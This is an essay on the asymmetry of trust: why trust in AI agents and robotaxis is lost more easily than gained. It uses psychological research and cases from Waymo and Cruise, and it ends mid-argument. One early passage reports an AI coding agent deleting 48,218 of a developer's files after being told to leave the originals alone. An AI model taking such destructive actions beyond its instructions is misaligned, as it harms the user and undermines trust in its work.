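# Why trust in AI is easier to lose than to gain, and what that means for rollout, disclosure and judging reliability

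## Trust, reliability and the claim that trust is easier to lose

Psychologists who study risk have long claimed that trust is easier to destroy than to build. The best-known version of this claim is the asymmetry principle, from Paul Slovic's *Perceived risk, trust, and democracy* (1993). Slovic was writing about the management of hazards such as nuclear power, where the people exposed to a risk cannot inspect the plant and have to decide whether to believe those who run it. Users of AI systems are in a similar position, because most of what they know about a system's record comes from their own experience with it, the news and the company that sells it.

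In September 2026 a developer was using Claude Code, Anthropic's AI programming agent, to repair software that analyses stock-option data. The first ten recovery tasks went well. On the eleventh, while clearing out a test copy, the agent followed 614 folders that were links to the developer's working files and deleted 48,218 of those files in under two minutes, according to *«Я щось зламав»* ("I broke something"), a 2026 article on the Ukrainian news site InternetUA. Judging the agent's reliability requires deciding how much the eleventh task should count against the other ten.

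Many Reddit users who replied to the developer's post thought the failure should count mainly against the developer, for neglecting basic working practice. Someone else might reply that the developer had told the agent to leave the original files alone. These views differ partly because "trust" and "reliability" cover several different things, and a failure can be relevant to one of them but barely relevant to another.

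### Trust, reliance and reliability

Trust is the willingness to be vulnerable to a person, organisation or system because one expects it to perform well or mean well. *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification* (Freel, Pias and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar definition, taken from the management scholar Denise Rousseau and colleagues. Confidence differs from trust because it doesn't require vulnerability. A person who has little to lose from a classifier's mistakes may feel sure of it and still not trust it with a decision that matters. Vulnerability also depends on the task, so a developer who lets an agent delete files on a working machine is vulnerable to it, while someone who asks the same model to recommend a film hardly is. Trustworthiness is the degree to which a system or its maker deserves to be trusted, whatever anyone believes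 about it.

Reliance is acting on a system's output, which people can do for reasons unrelated to trust. A hospital clerk whose employer has replaced the telephone interpreter with a translation program will use the program whatever she thinks of it. People can also trust a system without relying on it, as when someone is willing to ride in a driverless car but lives in a town that has none. Researchers sometimes conflate the two. Freel and colleagues suggest that trust in machines may be fairly resilient, and cite an older experiment in which people kept relying on an automated engine monitor after a simulated catastrophic failure. Those people may still have trusted the monitor, but someone with too much else to watch could rely on it without trusting it.

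A system's reliability is how often, and how badly, it fails under stated conditions of use. The definition includes severity because an error count doesn't measure it. In the experiment by Freel and colleagues, most participants watched a classifier label 14 images and get one wrong. The classifier's accuracy was about 92 per cent for all of these participants, but some saw it make a grave mistake and others a trivial one.

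The stated conditions matter just as much, as the robotaxi company Waymo found in November 2026. By then it had published figures for 271.3 million miles without a human driver. According to these figures, its cars had 82 per cent fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have had over the same distance, and 95 per cent fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths (about three instead of about 58).

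On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways after three of them drove into an active construction closure on 5 November and another tried to get round Highway Patrol cars holding back traffic on 6 November. Waymo said the construction-zone incidents had caused no injuries or collisions. But similar incidents had occurred in May, and the department called the freeway service an imminent hazard, according to ABC News' *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (2026).

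The company's figures and the department's ruling are compatible. Waymo's human benchmark leaves out freeways, so the 95 per cent figure is weak evidence about how the cars behave among traffic cones at freeway speed. The figure also depends on the software version. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Sataua (2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*) that the company keeps changing its software and vehicles, and that many of the miles were driven by a system that may differ from the present one.

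Waymo is also an example of a reliable system that people can distrust. Video of the Highway Patrol incident circulated widely. A San Franciscan who watched it and now refuses to take a Waymo across town distrusts the cars on the kind of street where their record is strongest.

Calibrated trust is trust that matches the system's actual reliability. For Waymo in November 2026, that would have meant high trust on city streets and caution at freeway roadworks, so calibration is more about how trust varies with conditions than about its general level. Reimer told Sataua that passengers expect the technology to work perfectly, and that companies could help them by being open about its limits, including the remote staff who step in when a car has trouble.

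Calibration is hard to measure because there is no agreed way to convert between measures of trust and measures of reliability. Freel and colleagues, for example, asked participants to rate their trust from one to five, while Waymo counts crashes per million miles. Researchers can instead check whether trust moves in the right direction when reliability changes, or whether people rely on a system more in the cases where it is right.

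### The system's competence and the maker's honesty

Surveys of trust in the bodies that manage risks have linked it to many qualities, including expertise, predictability and sympathy. Eiser and White (2006), in *A Psychological Approach to Understanding how Trust is Built and Lost*, reviewed this work and concluded that two or three dimensions cover most of these qualities: knowledge and expertise, care and concern, and openness and honesty. An earlier and very similar scheme, by the management scholars Roger Mayer, James Davis and David Schoorman, names ability, benevolence and integrity. With an AI system, these qualities are divided between the system and the company behind it. A passenger in a self-driving car judges the car on its competence, but judges the company on whether it cares about the passenger's safety and tells the truth about it.

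Cruise, the robotaxi company owned by General Motors, damaged both kinds of trust in October 2023. After another car hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi, the robotaxi braked hard but ran over her. It then tried to pull over and dragged her 20 feet, Fortune (2023) reported. California suspended the company's licence over safety concerns and the claim that Cruise had withheld video of the dragging from regulators, according to the Los Angeles Times (2023). The company later agreed to pay $500,000 to resolve a criminal charge of giving federal investigators a false record, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office in *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*.

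A software change can correct the manoeuvre that dragged the woman along the road, but it can't repair a false report. Dishonesty also damages trust in the system's competence, because so much of the evidence for competence comes from the maker. Waymo calculates its own safety record, but it uses crash reports that federal rules require it to file, so outsiders can repeat the calculation. Independent figures mean readers don't have to rely as much on the company's word. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reported that an independent study covering roughly 50 million miles found 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers.

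Single incidents seldom come with that kind of check, at least at first. In January 2026, a Waymo struck a child near a school in Santa Monica. The company wrote that its car had performed exactly as planned, detecting the child as soon as they came out from behind a tall SUV and braking hard. Federal regulators opened an investigation (Axios, *Feds investigating after Waymo robotaxi hits a child near a school*, 2026). People who believe the company's account may think better of the system than before, while those who don't have learned only that a driverless car hit a child.

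### Baseline and marginal trust

Eiser and White also distinguish baseline trust, the general level of trust someone holds before an event, from marginal trust, the change that one event or piece of news causes. In their example, someone who generally trusts weather forecasters may go out without an umbrella because of that trust. If it then rains, the drop in trust is the marginal change, and the person hears the next forecast with a slightly lower baseline.

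Most of the research they reviewed concerned baseline trust, meaning how much people already trust a group. In two postal surveys of their own, about the risks of mobile phones and of building on former industrial land, respondents rated their trust in various groups from 0 to 6. They gave scientists and doctors high ratings, and business and government low ones. Such rankings cannot show whether trust is easier to lose than to gain, because an industry may rank low after a single scandal or because people never expected a firm to speak frankly about the dangers of its own product. The asymmetry principle concerns marginal trust, which is how much trust falls after a bad event compared with how much it rises after a comparable good one.

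Suppose, for illustration, that one failure removes ten times as much trust as one success adds. If the agent does ten tasks well and fails disastrously on the eleventh, the developer's trust in it returns to where it started. If a failure weighs only three times as much as a success, the developer still trusts the agent more than at the start. If it weighs a hundred times as much, the agent needs another 90 good tasks to bring trust back to its starting level. All three cases fit the claim that trust is easier to lose than to gain, but they call for quite different conduct from a developer or regulator. The calculation also assumes that people notice every success, which Slovic thought they do not.

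### The asymmetry principle

The idea is older than the research. A proverb that Eiser and White quote has trust arriving on foot and leaving on horseback, and Slovic wrote in the same spirit that it can be "destroyed in an instant by a single mishap or mistake". Slovic's version has four parts:

1. People notice bad events more readily than good ones. A crash has a date and a place, while a day of safe running is hardly an event at all.
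2. Among the events that people do notice, bad ones change their trust by more than good ones do.
3. People find the sources of bad news more credible than the sources of good news.
4. Distrust, once it has started, sustains itself. People who distrust a system avoid it and so miss the experience that might have changed their minds, and they read new events in the light of the distrust they already have.

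Any one of these claims could be true without the others, and each calls for a different remedy. If the only problem were that successes go unnoticed, a company could build considerable trust by publishing its record, as Waymo does. If people discount good news because of who delivers it, the same figures would be more persuasive coming from an independent study. If distrust keeps people away from a system altogether, better figures from any source may reach only those who already use it. Slovic's data, on statements about a nuclear plant, mainly concern how much weight people give to good and bad events, so evidence for that claim does not establish the others.

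### Three claims that need separate arguments

People who warn that trust is fragile tend to conflate three claims. The descriptive claim is that people react more strongly to failures than to successes. The normative claim is that they are right to do so. The practical claim is that developers and regulators should plan for this reaction.

Evidence that trust is easier to lose than to gain does not show that it should be. Slovic did defend the public, up to a point. His 1993 paper rejects the explanation that conflict over risk comes from public ignorance or irrationality. It attributes the conflict to a highly participatory form of democracy, amplified by technological and social changes that systematically destroy trust. This does not establish that people give a failure the weight it deserves, which depends on what the failure reveals about the system. The deletion of 48,218 files should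 weigh heavily if the agent would follow such pointers every time it met them, and much less if the fault was a rare accident. Trust can also fail to drop when it should. If a catastrophic failure ought to have put people off the engine monitor, then the participants who kept using it reacted too little.

The practical claim, that companies should plan for trust being easier to lose than to gain, holds whether or not the public's reaction is fair, since a company has to live with that reaction either way. But the claim leaves open how to plan. A company that expects the public to overreact could roll out slowly and make failures rarer, or it could hide them. Choosing between these requires a view of what the planning is for. The most defensible aim is calibrated trust, meaning trust that matches the system's reliability, even if that sometimes means lower trust. By that standard, a company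 that keeps trust high by hiding its failures has done wrong even if nobody finds out.

The robotaxi cases raise three practical questions. The first is what a system should have to demonstrate before its maker extends it to more people or to riskier uses. Waymo paused its freeway rides after the incidents in May, brought them back gradually from late July and had to stop them again in November. The second is whom the maker should tell when a system fails or nearly fails, how soon and in how much detail. Cruise had footage that was bound to reduce trust in the company, and withholding it made matters worse. The third is how to combine 271 million miles, about three serious crashes and a few cars straying into roadworks in one judgment of how reliable the system is.

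## The greater weight of bad events

The second part of Slovic's principle, that a bad event changes trust more than a good one does, grew out of research on how people judge one another's character. In 1986 the psychologists Myron Rothbart and Bernadette Park listed 150 traits, with roughly equal numbers of flattering, neutral and unflattering ones. They asked people how many acts it would take to convince them that someone had each trait, and how many contrary acts would convince them that the person didn't. People wanted a lot of evidence before they would call someone honest, but very little to change their minds. The reverse was true of unflattering traits such as dishonesty, which people were quick to attribute to someone and slow to reconsider.

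Rothbart and Park asked only 10 or 11 people each kind of question, and the acts were imaginary. *Perceived changes in trait attributions to others and the self* (Sanbonmatsu, Adams and White, 2022) used most of the same list of traits to ask about people's actual pasts. In that study, 53 American undergraduates estimated how often they had changed their minds about whether someone had each of 133 traits. They remembered revising good impressions more often than bad ones. Part of the reason is that good impressions are more common, so people have more of them to lose, but Sanbonmatsu and colleagues gave more weight to the rarity of bad behaviour. Even dishonest people are honest some of the time, so an honest act is weak evidence that someone is honest. Because honest people seldom lie, a lie is stronger evidence that someone is dishonest. If that is right, the asymmetry may be partly reasonable.

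How much more bad events weigh than good ones also depends on the trait being judged. Tausch, Kenworthy and Hewstone (2007), in *The confirmability and disconfirmability of trait concepts revisited*, separated traits of warmth, which psychologists usually take to include sincerity and kindness, from traits of competence. Bad acts weighed much more than good ones for warmth, but the difference shrank or disappeared for competence. An engineer who once got a calculation wrong can still be a good engineer, while someone who once sold a friend's secrets is hard to think of as loyal. If people judge companies as they judge colleagues, a lie by the maker of a system should reduce trust more than a mistake by the system, and Cruise's false report would have harmed the company more than its car's manoeuvre did.

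### Forty-five news items about a nuclear plant

Slovic and his colleagues applied the idea to an institution by giving 103 students 45 invented news items about the management of a nuclear power plant, 26 good and 19 bad. For each item, the students said whether it would raise or lower their trust in the people running the plant, and rated the size of the effect from 1 to 7.

Slovic reported that 50.0 per cent of the students rated the news that people living near the plant were less healthy than average 6 or 7, while 18.3 per cent gave those ratings to the news that they were healthier than average. The most effective good news was that a board of local citizens had the power to close the plant, which 38.4 per cent rated 6 or 7.

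Counting only the top two ratings can exaggerate the gap, because a modest difference in averages may become a large difference at the extremes. In *Information Specificity and Hazard Risk Potential as Moderators of Trust Asymmetry*, the forerunner of their 2006 review, White and Eiser (2005) reanalyzed the data using the average of all the ratings. Bad items lowered trust by 4.73 points on average and good ones raised it by 3.07, so the asymmetry remained, but at about 1.5 to 1. At that rate, the developer whose agent deleted the files on its eleventh task would still have gained trust overall. Few people would expect that, because the deletion did far more harm than any one of the earlier tasks did good. The ratio is an average over a mixed list of news items, so it doesn't predict how much trust a single disaster will destroy.

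Eiser and White ranked the individual items by average effect. The five most damaging were falsified records, employees drunk on the job, the lack of an adequate emergency plan, a cover-up and an official lying to the government. Three of these are cases of dishonesty and the other two are negligence. A serious accident that the plant brought under control ranked second from the bottom of the bad news, above only a failure to give to local charities, and an accident at a plant in another state was not much higher. The list had no item about a disaster that got out of hand, so the study doesn't show how much trust a meltdown would destroy. But the students judged managers rather mildly for the contained accident, which fits poorly with Slovic's remark that a single mishap can be enough to destroy trust.

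A clean record did little to build trust. Five years without problems ranked in the middle of the good news, and one year without problems ranked above only three items: no evidence of withheld information, compliance with regulations and gifts to charity. The top items gave local people a say over the plant or described how its managers would behave. The board that could close the plant ranked first, followed by a quick response to any sign of trouble, a local advisory board and careful training of employees.

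### People who have already made up their minds

Nuclear power was a controversial choice of industry, and Slovic's students may have reacted strongly to bad news because it agreed with what they already thought. Psychologists call this confirmatory bias, and distinguish it from negativity bias, the general tendency to give bad information more weight. Researchers can tell the two apart by studying people who like the industry. If negativity bias is the cause, bad news should outweigh good news for them too, but if confirmatory bias is the cause, good news should have the greater effect.

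Cvetkovich, Siegrist and colleagues (2002), in *New Information and Social Trust*, looked for the influence of earlier opinions in two surveys, one about nuclear power and one about the food supply. People who distrusted the industry had less trust than the others after both good and bad news. This shows that old opinions persist, but it doesn't show that bad news moved the distrustful any further. The nuclear survey provided better evidence because participants also rated how informative each item was. Those with little trust in the industry found bad news more informative than good news, and more informative than trusting people found it.

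Poortinga and Pidgeon (2004) made a more direct comparison in *Trust, the Asymmetry Principle, and the Role of Prior Beliefs*. They questioned 396 people in Britain about genetically modified food, which public opinion there tended to oppose. Across the whole sample, bad events affected trust more than good ones, as in Slovic's study. But people with clear views for or against the technology interpreted events to suit those views, as confirmatory bias predicts. Among people with intermediate attitudes, bad events still had the greater effect.

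People with intermediate views provide the best test of negativity bias, since good and bad news should fit their views about equally well. The test is imperfect because someone with an intermediate score may still lean slightly against modified food, which could produce some of the same effect. Still, the result suggests that confirmatory bias is not the whole explanation. The result also matters for any new technology, because many people will not yet have had a reason to form a firm opinion about it.

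Firm opinions can protect trust as well as distrust. *Of first impressions, shattered trust, and apology*, a 2025 article about trust in teams, lists both the asymmetry principle and confirmatory bias as accounts of how people update their trust. It adds that new information changes judgments of trust less as a relationship becomes established. If so, the same failure should do the most damage early, before people have settled on an opinion.

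### Single events and standing policies

Slovic's list included both single events, such as an accident at another plant, and policies that apply day after day, such as careful selection and training of staff. White and Eiser expected policies to affect trust more, because a policy is evidence about many occasions and an event is evidence about only one. They sorted the original items into events and policies, then wrote new items with a sharper distinction and tested those on a few dozen people. The table shows the average size of the effect on trust in nuclear managers, whether trust rose or fell. The original ratings ran to 7 and the new ones to 3, so only the ratios can be compared between the two sets.

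| News about nuclear managers | Bad news | Good news | Ratio of bad to good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original items: single events | 5.10 | 2.50 | 2.0 |
| Original items: policies | 4.35 | 3.64 | 1.2 |
| New items: single events | 1.55 | 0.83 | 1.9 |
| New items: policies | 1.68 | 1.69 | 1.0 |

The asymmetry appeared mostly with single events, where bad news affected trust about twice as much as good news. It disappeared with the new policy items, mostly because a good policy raised trust far more than a good event did. Among the original items, bad events lowered trust even more than bad policies did, which White and Eiser had not predicted.

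The original items are weaker evidence than the new ones because Slovic did not write them with this comparison in mind. The bad events included drunkenness at work and falsified records, so their high average may partly reflect how disgraceful those particular events were. The new items reduce that problem, and the ratio for single events hardly changed. The sample was small, though, and the result would be more secure if other researchers had repeated it with a larger one.

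Eiser and White suggest that the difference arises partly because a bad event is usually a distinct incident, whereas policies, good or bad, are rather vague and don't stand out. They advise organisations that want more trust to describe policies that constrain their conduct over time, instead of advertising occasions when they did well. The answers that Poortinga and Pidgeon received are consistent with this advice. Labelling modified products, consulting the public, making companies liable for damage and providing a test to detect modified produce all emerged as particularly important for maintaining trust in the regulation of the technology.

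If the same is true of software agents, a user should gain more trust from learning that an agent now asks before it deletes anything than from watching it finish another task. But the participants in these experiments took the policies they rated as fact, whereas a company that announces a policy still has to persuade people that it will follow it.

### Less frightening hazards

White and Eiser also wrote six good news items and six bad ones, then told some participants that the items concerned nuclear power and others that they concerned pharmaceuticals, an industry people viewed less negatively. Bad news lowered trust in nuclear power more than good news raised it, but the reverse was true for pharmaceuticals.

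This is strong evidence against a universal rule, because the news was the same and only the industry changed. It is less clear why the industry mattered. Medicines are more popular than nuclear power, which would fit confirmatory bias, but they also seem less likely to cause a catastrophe. People may reasonably react more to bad news when the worst outcome is a meltdown. An experiment with only two industries can't separate the effect of liking an industry from the effect of fearing it.

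The reversal was also less complete than the overall averages suggest, because it came from policies. A good policy at a drug company raised trust more than a bad one lowered it, but according to Eiser and White, single bad events still had more effect than single good ones in both industries. Good general opinions of an industry may therefore protect it less when something specific goes wrong than when the bad news is about its policies.

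The clearest exception comes from a study of tourism. In *Trust in the Safety of Tourist Destinations*, Eitzinger and Wiedemann (2008) asked 640 people online how the presence or absence of proper safety measures would affect their trust in a holiday destination. The presence of a measure raised trust at least as much as its absence lowered it, and sometimes more. Eitzinger and Wiedemann attribute the difference from Slovic's results to the source of the risk, since tourists choose their destination but people don't choose to live near a badly run reactor. They also think positive expectations and earlier trust play a part.

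The tourism study may instead have found symmetry because it tested safety measures, which are closer to policies than to events. White and Eiser found little or no asymmetry for policies, even at nuclear plants. A test with hotel fires and successful evacuations might have given a different result. The tourism study shows that trust can be symmetrical, but not that it is symmetrical because the risk is voluntary.

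The asymmetry also appears outside industries with a bad reputation. Conchie and Burns (2008), in *Trust and risk communication in high-risk organisations*, questioned 393 student nurses about occupational risks and their trust in those who manage them. The answers were consistent with the asymmetry principle, although nursing does not have nuclear power's bad reputation. Personal exposure may matter more than reputation, since nurses face the risks themselves and have less choice about them than tourists do.

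### Whether the good news was as good as the bad news was bad

These comparisons depend on the good and bad items being equally strong, and it is not clear that Slovic's were. Some of the worst items had no equal among the good ones. Falsifying records is a scandal, for example, whereas employees being sober at work is too ordinary to be reported. Leaving out the unmatched bad items would have lowered the average effect of the bad news, so the figure of 4.73 partly reflects the researchers' choice of items.

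The list included several pairs of opposites, such as good records and poor ones, public hearings and none, and better and worse health nearby. These pairs don't solve the problem, because items with opposite wording are not necessarily equally strong. People expect a nuclear plant to keep good records, so they learn little when they hear that it does.

The health items are an even worse match. Radiation could make a plant's neighbours ill, but good management wouldn't make them healthier than average. A student who gave the good news a low rating may have seen no reason to credit the managers with it. A bias towards bad news therefore probably doesn't explain all of the gap between 50.0 and 18.3 per cent, the study's most striking contrast.

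Money makes outcomes easier to compare. In *Vulnerability or resilience?* (Zhu, Yao and Jiang, 2023), 138 Chinese students played a game in which they could take a safe 10 yuan or let an unseen partner decide how much they got. A fair partner would leave the student with 15 yuan and a selfish one with 8. The partner was not real, and a computer generated the choice. The students rated from 1 to 9 how strongly they preferred to take the risk, learned the partner's decision, and then rated their preference again for a second round. News of a selfish choice lowered their willingness more than news of a fair one raised it, though the result only just reached the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.050). When the researchers presented the same outcomes as the result of a lottery, they found no significant difference between the effects of good and bad news.

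The comparison is fairer than Slovic's in two ways. Before learning the outcome, the students had put the chance of a fair split at a little over half, so neither outcome should have surprised them much. Compared with the safe option, a selfish partner cost the student 2 yuan and a fair one earned them 5, so the bad news had the greater effect even though less money was at stake. The lottery result suggests that people were reacting to being cheated and not just to the loss, which again points to bad news weighing most when it is about intentions.

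In a second experiment, another 148 students received the information as a description instead of experiencing an outcome, and good and bad information had about equal effects. Slovic's students also had only descriptions to go on, but they showed a clear asymmetry. So bad news can outweigh good when people only read about it, but it doesn't always. The subject of the news must matter as well, since the experiment involved a small sum of money and Slovic's students read about a nuclear plant.

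### Forecasts and real changes of mind

Apart from the trust game, most of these experiments asked people to predict their own reactions. In Slovic's study, students read about 45 events at an imaginary plant and predicted how much each would change their trust. People may not be good at this. *Beliefs, Attitudes, and Intentions toward Nuclear Energy before and after Chernobyl* (1989) reports a survey of Dutch citizens taken two months before the 1986 accident and three times after it. The changes people reported in their own attitudes were only weakly related to the changes the researchers observed. If people struggle to tell how much a real disaster has changed their opinion, their predictions about invented news deserve some scepticism.

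Inaccurate predictions can produce an asymmetry only if people misjudge good and bad news to different degrees. They may do so because many already believe that trust is easily lost, as in the proverb that it leaves on horseback. Someone who believes this may say that bad news would greatly lower their trust, regardless of how much it actually would.

The rating scale is also limited, because a 5 for bad news and a 5 for good news may not stand for equal amounts of trust. Participants judged each item separately, so the ratings don't show how many good events would make up for a bad one. Eiser and White acknowledge that their experiments dealt only with single pieces of information, and that people might react quite differently to a series.

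Surveys taken before and after real events don't rely on forecasts. Eiser and two colleagues happened to send out a questionnaire about nuclear power shortly before Chernobyl, and they questioned the same people again afterwards. Opposition had grown, both to a plant about 16 kilometres away and to any new one. But the shift was modest, and people's attitudes before the accident still predicted their attitudes after it well. In *Acceptance of nuclear power*, Siegrist and Visschers (2013) surveyed 463 people in German-speaking Switzerland once before the Fukushima accident of 2011 and twice after it. They also found that acceptance of nuclear power fell moderately and that individual attitudes were rather stable.

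Public attitudes can worsen without a catastrophe. *Nuclear waste* (1987) surveyed 805 people in south-west England before and after a television documentary about the safety of the Sellafield reprocessing plant, at the other end of the country. Their attitudes moved significantly against nuclear power.

The timing of a survey can change its result. In the Dutch sample, attitudes were more hostile to nuclear power a month after Chernobyl and had softened five months later, so a researcher who stopped at six months would have reported a recovery. But by the end of 1987, attitudes were more hostile than ever.

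Distance from the event matters at least as much. *Public Perceptions of Climate Change and Energy Futures* (Poortinga and Aoyagi, 2013) compared national surveys from before and after Fukushima. British attitudes to nuclear power stayed remarkably stable, while the Japanese public, already less supportive before the accident, appeared to have lost all trust in nuclear safety and regulation. Poortinga and Aoyagi call the comparison crude because the surveys were not designed specifically to measure the effects of Fukushima. The contrast still makes sense, since the Japanese learned much more about their own regulators and power companies from the accident than the British did about theirs. The same accident can therefore be consistent with both the proverb and the studies that find only modest change.

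Unlike the experiments, these surveys measure real changes in trust, but they lack the experiments' comparison between good and bad events. It is hard to imagine good news about nuclear power as big as Chernobyl. The surveys can therefore show that trust sometimes withstands a disaster, but not that it responds as strongly to good news as to bad.

Evidence about recovery is a stronger challenge to Slovic. In *Trust in Biotechnology Risk Managers*, James and Marks (2006) used European opinion surveys to follow British confidence in the companies, universities and public bodies responsible for biotechnology. In the late 1990s the British press reported a series of food scares, including claims that genetically modified potatoes had harmed laboratory rats. Confidence fell from 40.19 per cent in 1996 to 34.39 per cent in 1999. It then rose faster than it had fallen, reaching 50.30 per cent by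 2002, even though the government admitted in 2000 that farmers had unknowingly sown unapproved modified seed on up to 600 farms.

Press coverage declined after 1999 and became relatively more positive, so the recovery may partly reflect better news. That would fit the principle that a single bad event outweighs a single good one, since confidence could still rise quickly if there were enough good news or little enough bad. The recovery is harder to reconcile with the idea that distrust sustains itself once it has started.

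### How much of the principle survives

The principle that bad events affect trust more than good ones is best supported for industries that people already distrust and think dangerous. There, one specific bad event lowers trust by about twice as much as one specific good event raises it, at least by people's own ratings. People without firm views may also give bad news more weight. The difference between the effects of good and bad policies is small or absent. When people regard an industry more favourably, or choose to take a risk, good news can affect trust as much as bad news or more, although single bad events may still weigh more.

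The factor of two is the least certain part, because it comes from two sets of ratings about nuclear plants and depends on how bad the events are. That makes it a poor basis for estimating how many successful tasks an AI agent needs to regain trust after a serious failure. The differences between situations are a better guide. They suggest that a robotaxi crash will reduce trust more among pedestrians who never agreed to share the street with the car than a similarly serious mistake by an agent will among developers who chose to install it.

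## Whether bad news is believed more than good news

Slovic claims that people find the sources of bad news more credible. This is easily confused with the claims that the press prefers to report bad news and that people prefer to repeat it. Any of the three would leave the public with a gloomy view of an industry, but only Slovic's is about whether people believe the news. Someone who reads about ten robotaxi crashes may judge each report sensibly and still underestimate the cars' safety, because nobody wrote about the safe journeys.

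### What newspapers print

Slovic illustrates selection by the press with two studies of radiation and cancer that the *Journal of the American Medical Association* published back to back on 20 March 1991. One found a raised risk of leukaemia among men who had worked at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, while the other found no increase in cancer among people living near nuclear plants. Two researchers searched databases of 168 North American daily newspapers for the following week and found far more coverage of the leukaemia study.

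One pair of studies can't show that editors were choosing bad news, because editors may prefer a study that finds something to one that finds nothing. In 2002 the University of Bristol described a broader comparison of press releases and newspaper coverage of medical research. Good and bad news were equally likely to go out in a press release, but newspapers printed the bad news more often, so journalists must have done much of the selecting. Newspapers also favoured observational studies, which are more prone to bias, and that is, if anything, a reason to believe their bad medical news a little less.

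Readers could in principle allow for selective reporting. If newspapers report nearly every serious crash by a driverless car, a month without such a report is good news about the cars. But as Slovic pointed out, people rarely notice the days when nothing goes wrong.

### What people repeat

Jagiello and Hills (2018), in *Bad News Has Wings*, studied how information changes as people pass it on. They arranged 154 people in 14 chains. The first person in each chain read four articles about either nuclear energy or food additives, which together contained 21 favourable and 21 unfavourable statements. That person wrote a message for the next, who saw only the message and wrote another, and so on down the chain.

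Across all the messages, 74 per cent of the statements about nuclear energy were negative, compared with 65 per cent of those about food additives. The nuclear messages became more negative as people passed them on. The food messages showed no statistically significant increase in negativity, but the difference between the two trends wasn't significant either. The experiment is therefore only weak evidence that messages about frightening subjects become more negative at a faster rate.

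Each chain split in two at the sixth position. On one branch, the sixth person received the original balanced articles as well as the fifth person's message. These people distorted 20 per cent of statements, compared with 61 per cent on the other branch, but their messages about nuclear energy were not significantly less negative. With only seven chains per topic, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate improvement. Still, their messages were much more negative than those of the first people in the chains, who had read the same articles, so the articles seem to have had less influence on people who had also read an alarming message.

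People may pass on a warning they only half believe because a friend might need it, whereas reassurance is seldom worth repeating. But repetition can change beliefs. When Jagiello and Hills asked people to rate the risk before and after reading, the average rating rose by about 13 points on a 100-point scale, with no significant difference between the two topics. It rose less among people who already knew more about the subject. A public that believed good and bad news equally could still become more worried because more of what it heard was bad.

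### What people believe

Slovic's evidence about belief came from surveys on the risks of chemicals. People generally had little confidence that animal tests could predict effects on human health. But when they heard that a test had found that a chemical caused cancer in animals, they had considerable confidence in that test.

In *Better Negative than Positive*, Siegrist and Cvetkovich (2001) examined the effect in three studies. In the first, people trusted research that found a health risk more than research that found little risk, however credible the source was. In the second, their confidence in a result increased with the size of the risk it indicated. In the third, which used animal tests of a food additive, people had more confidence in tests that showed harm than in tests that showed none.

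It is partly good scientific sense to believe bad news more than good news. A trial on fifty rats can easily miss a small increase in cancer, so finding no increase is often weaker evidence than finding one. A large effect is also harder to put down to chance than a small one. A credible source did not reduce the difference in belief, which suggests that distrust of the source was not the only reason people doubted good news.

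A stricter test keeps the facts the same and changes only the wording. The psychologist Benjamin Hilbig ran three such experiments, which Pacific Standard's *Sad But True* describes. In one, half the participants read that 80 per cent of German marriages lasted ten years or longer, and the other half read that 20 per cent of couples divorced within a decade. In all three experiments, people judged the facts more truthful when they were worded negatively. The effects were medium to large, between 0.60 and 0.82 standard deviations.

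Those figures come from *Less Than I Expected and oh so True*, in which Jaffé and Greifeneder then failed to reproduce the effect. They wrote eight true statements about German-speaking women in Hilbig's format, each with a positive wording (such as "70 per cent do not text while driving") and a negative one ("30 per cent text while driving"). The 182 students accepted 56 per cent of the statements in the positive wording and 50 per cent in the negative, a small effect in the opposite direction.

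Jaffé and Greifeneder suspected that expectations were responsible, because some of Hilbig's negative figures seemed pleasantly low to them. They lowered the negative figures in their own statements to less than people expected, and raised the positive ones to match. Hilbig's effect returned, and 114 new participants accepted 55 per cent of the negative statements and 43 per cent of the positive ones. A last experiment, with 234 people, used figures both above and below what people expected. Participants accepted 57 per cent of the negative statements when the figure was lower than expected, and 45 per cent when it was higher.

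Wishful thinking may explain why people believed surprisingly low figures for bad things, but it should also have made them more willing to believe surprisingly high figures for good things, and for those it made no difference whether the figure was surprisingly high or low. The cause is still unclear, but negative wording evidently doesn't make a statement more believable in general. A company that says its agent fails in 2 per cent of tasks may be more convincing than one that says its agent succeeds in 98 per cent, but perhaps only if readers expected a higher failure rate.

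### Bad news about oneself

People often believe good news more readily than bad when it is about themselves. Gamp and Renner (2016) report in *Pre-Feedback Risk Expectancies and Reception of Low-Risk Health Feedback* that many studies have found people less willing to accept that their own health risk is high than that it is low. Their own experiments show that people can resist good news too. In the first, 187 people answered questions about their risk of an invented illness and were randomly given a result of either 28 or 38 per cent. Among those told 28 per cent, people who had expected a higher figure later rated their risk at 4.20 on a ten-point scale, while those who had expected a lower one rated it at 2.62.

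The first group had been more worried to begin with, so the gap doesn't show that they rejected the news. But expectations clearly mattered more than the result. Across all participants, those told 38 per cent gave an average rating of 3.73 and those told 28 per cent gave 3.61.

How people interpreted the news depended heavily on their existing views, as in Poortinga and Pidgeon's survey on genetically modified food. A developer who has built a business around an AI agent may doubt a report of deleted files that a sceptic accepts at once, because the report conflicts with the developer's experience and would be expensive if true.

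### When doubting good news is reasonable

Whether people should believe bad news more readily is a separate question. When the news comes from someone with a stake in the matter, there is a good argument that they often should:

1. A developer gains if people believe its system is safe.
2. It will therefore tend to call the system safe whether or not it is.
3. A statement is evidence for a conclusion only if people are more likely to make it when the conclusion is true than when it is false.
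4. The developer's assurance is therefore weak evidence of safety.
5. Admitting a serious fault costs a developer money and reputation, so it will rarely do so unless the fault is real.
6. An admission is therefore strong evidence of a fault.

The likelihood ratio measures the strength of such evidence. It is how many times more probable a statement is if the system is safe than if it is unsafe. The percentages in the table are invented. For a listener who starts out thinking safe and unsafe equally likely, the last column shows the probability they should assign to the system being safe after hearing each statement.

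| Statement | Probability if safe | Probability if unsafe | Likelihood ratio | Chance that the system is safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer says the system is safe | 95% | 80% | 1.2 | 54% |
| Developer admits a serious fault | 1% | 20% | 0.05 | 5% |
| Campaign group calls it dangerous | 60% | 90% | 0.67 | 40% |
| Campaign group calls it safe | 10% | 1% | 10 | 91% |
| Outside evaluator finds the risk low | 90% | 15% | 6 | 86% |

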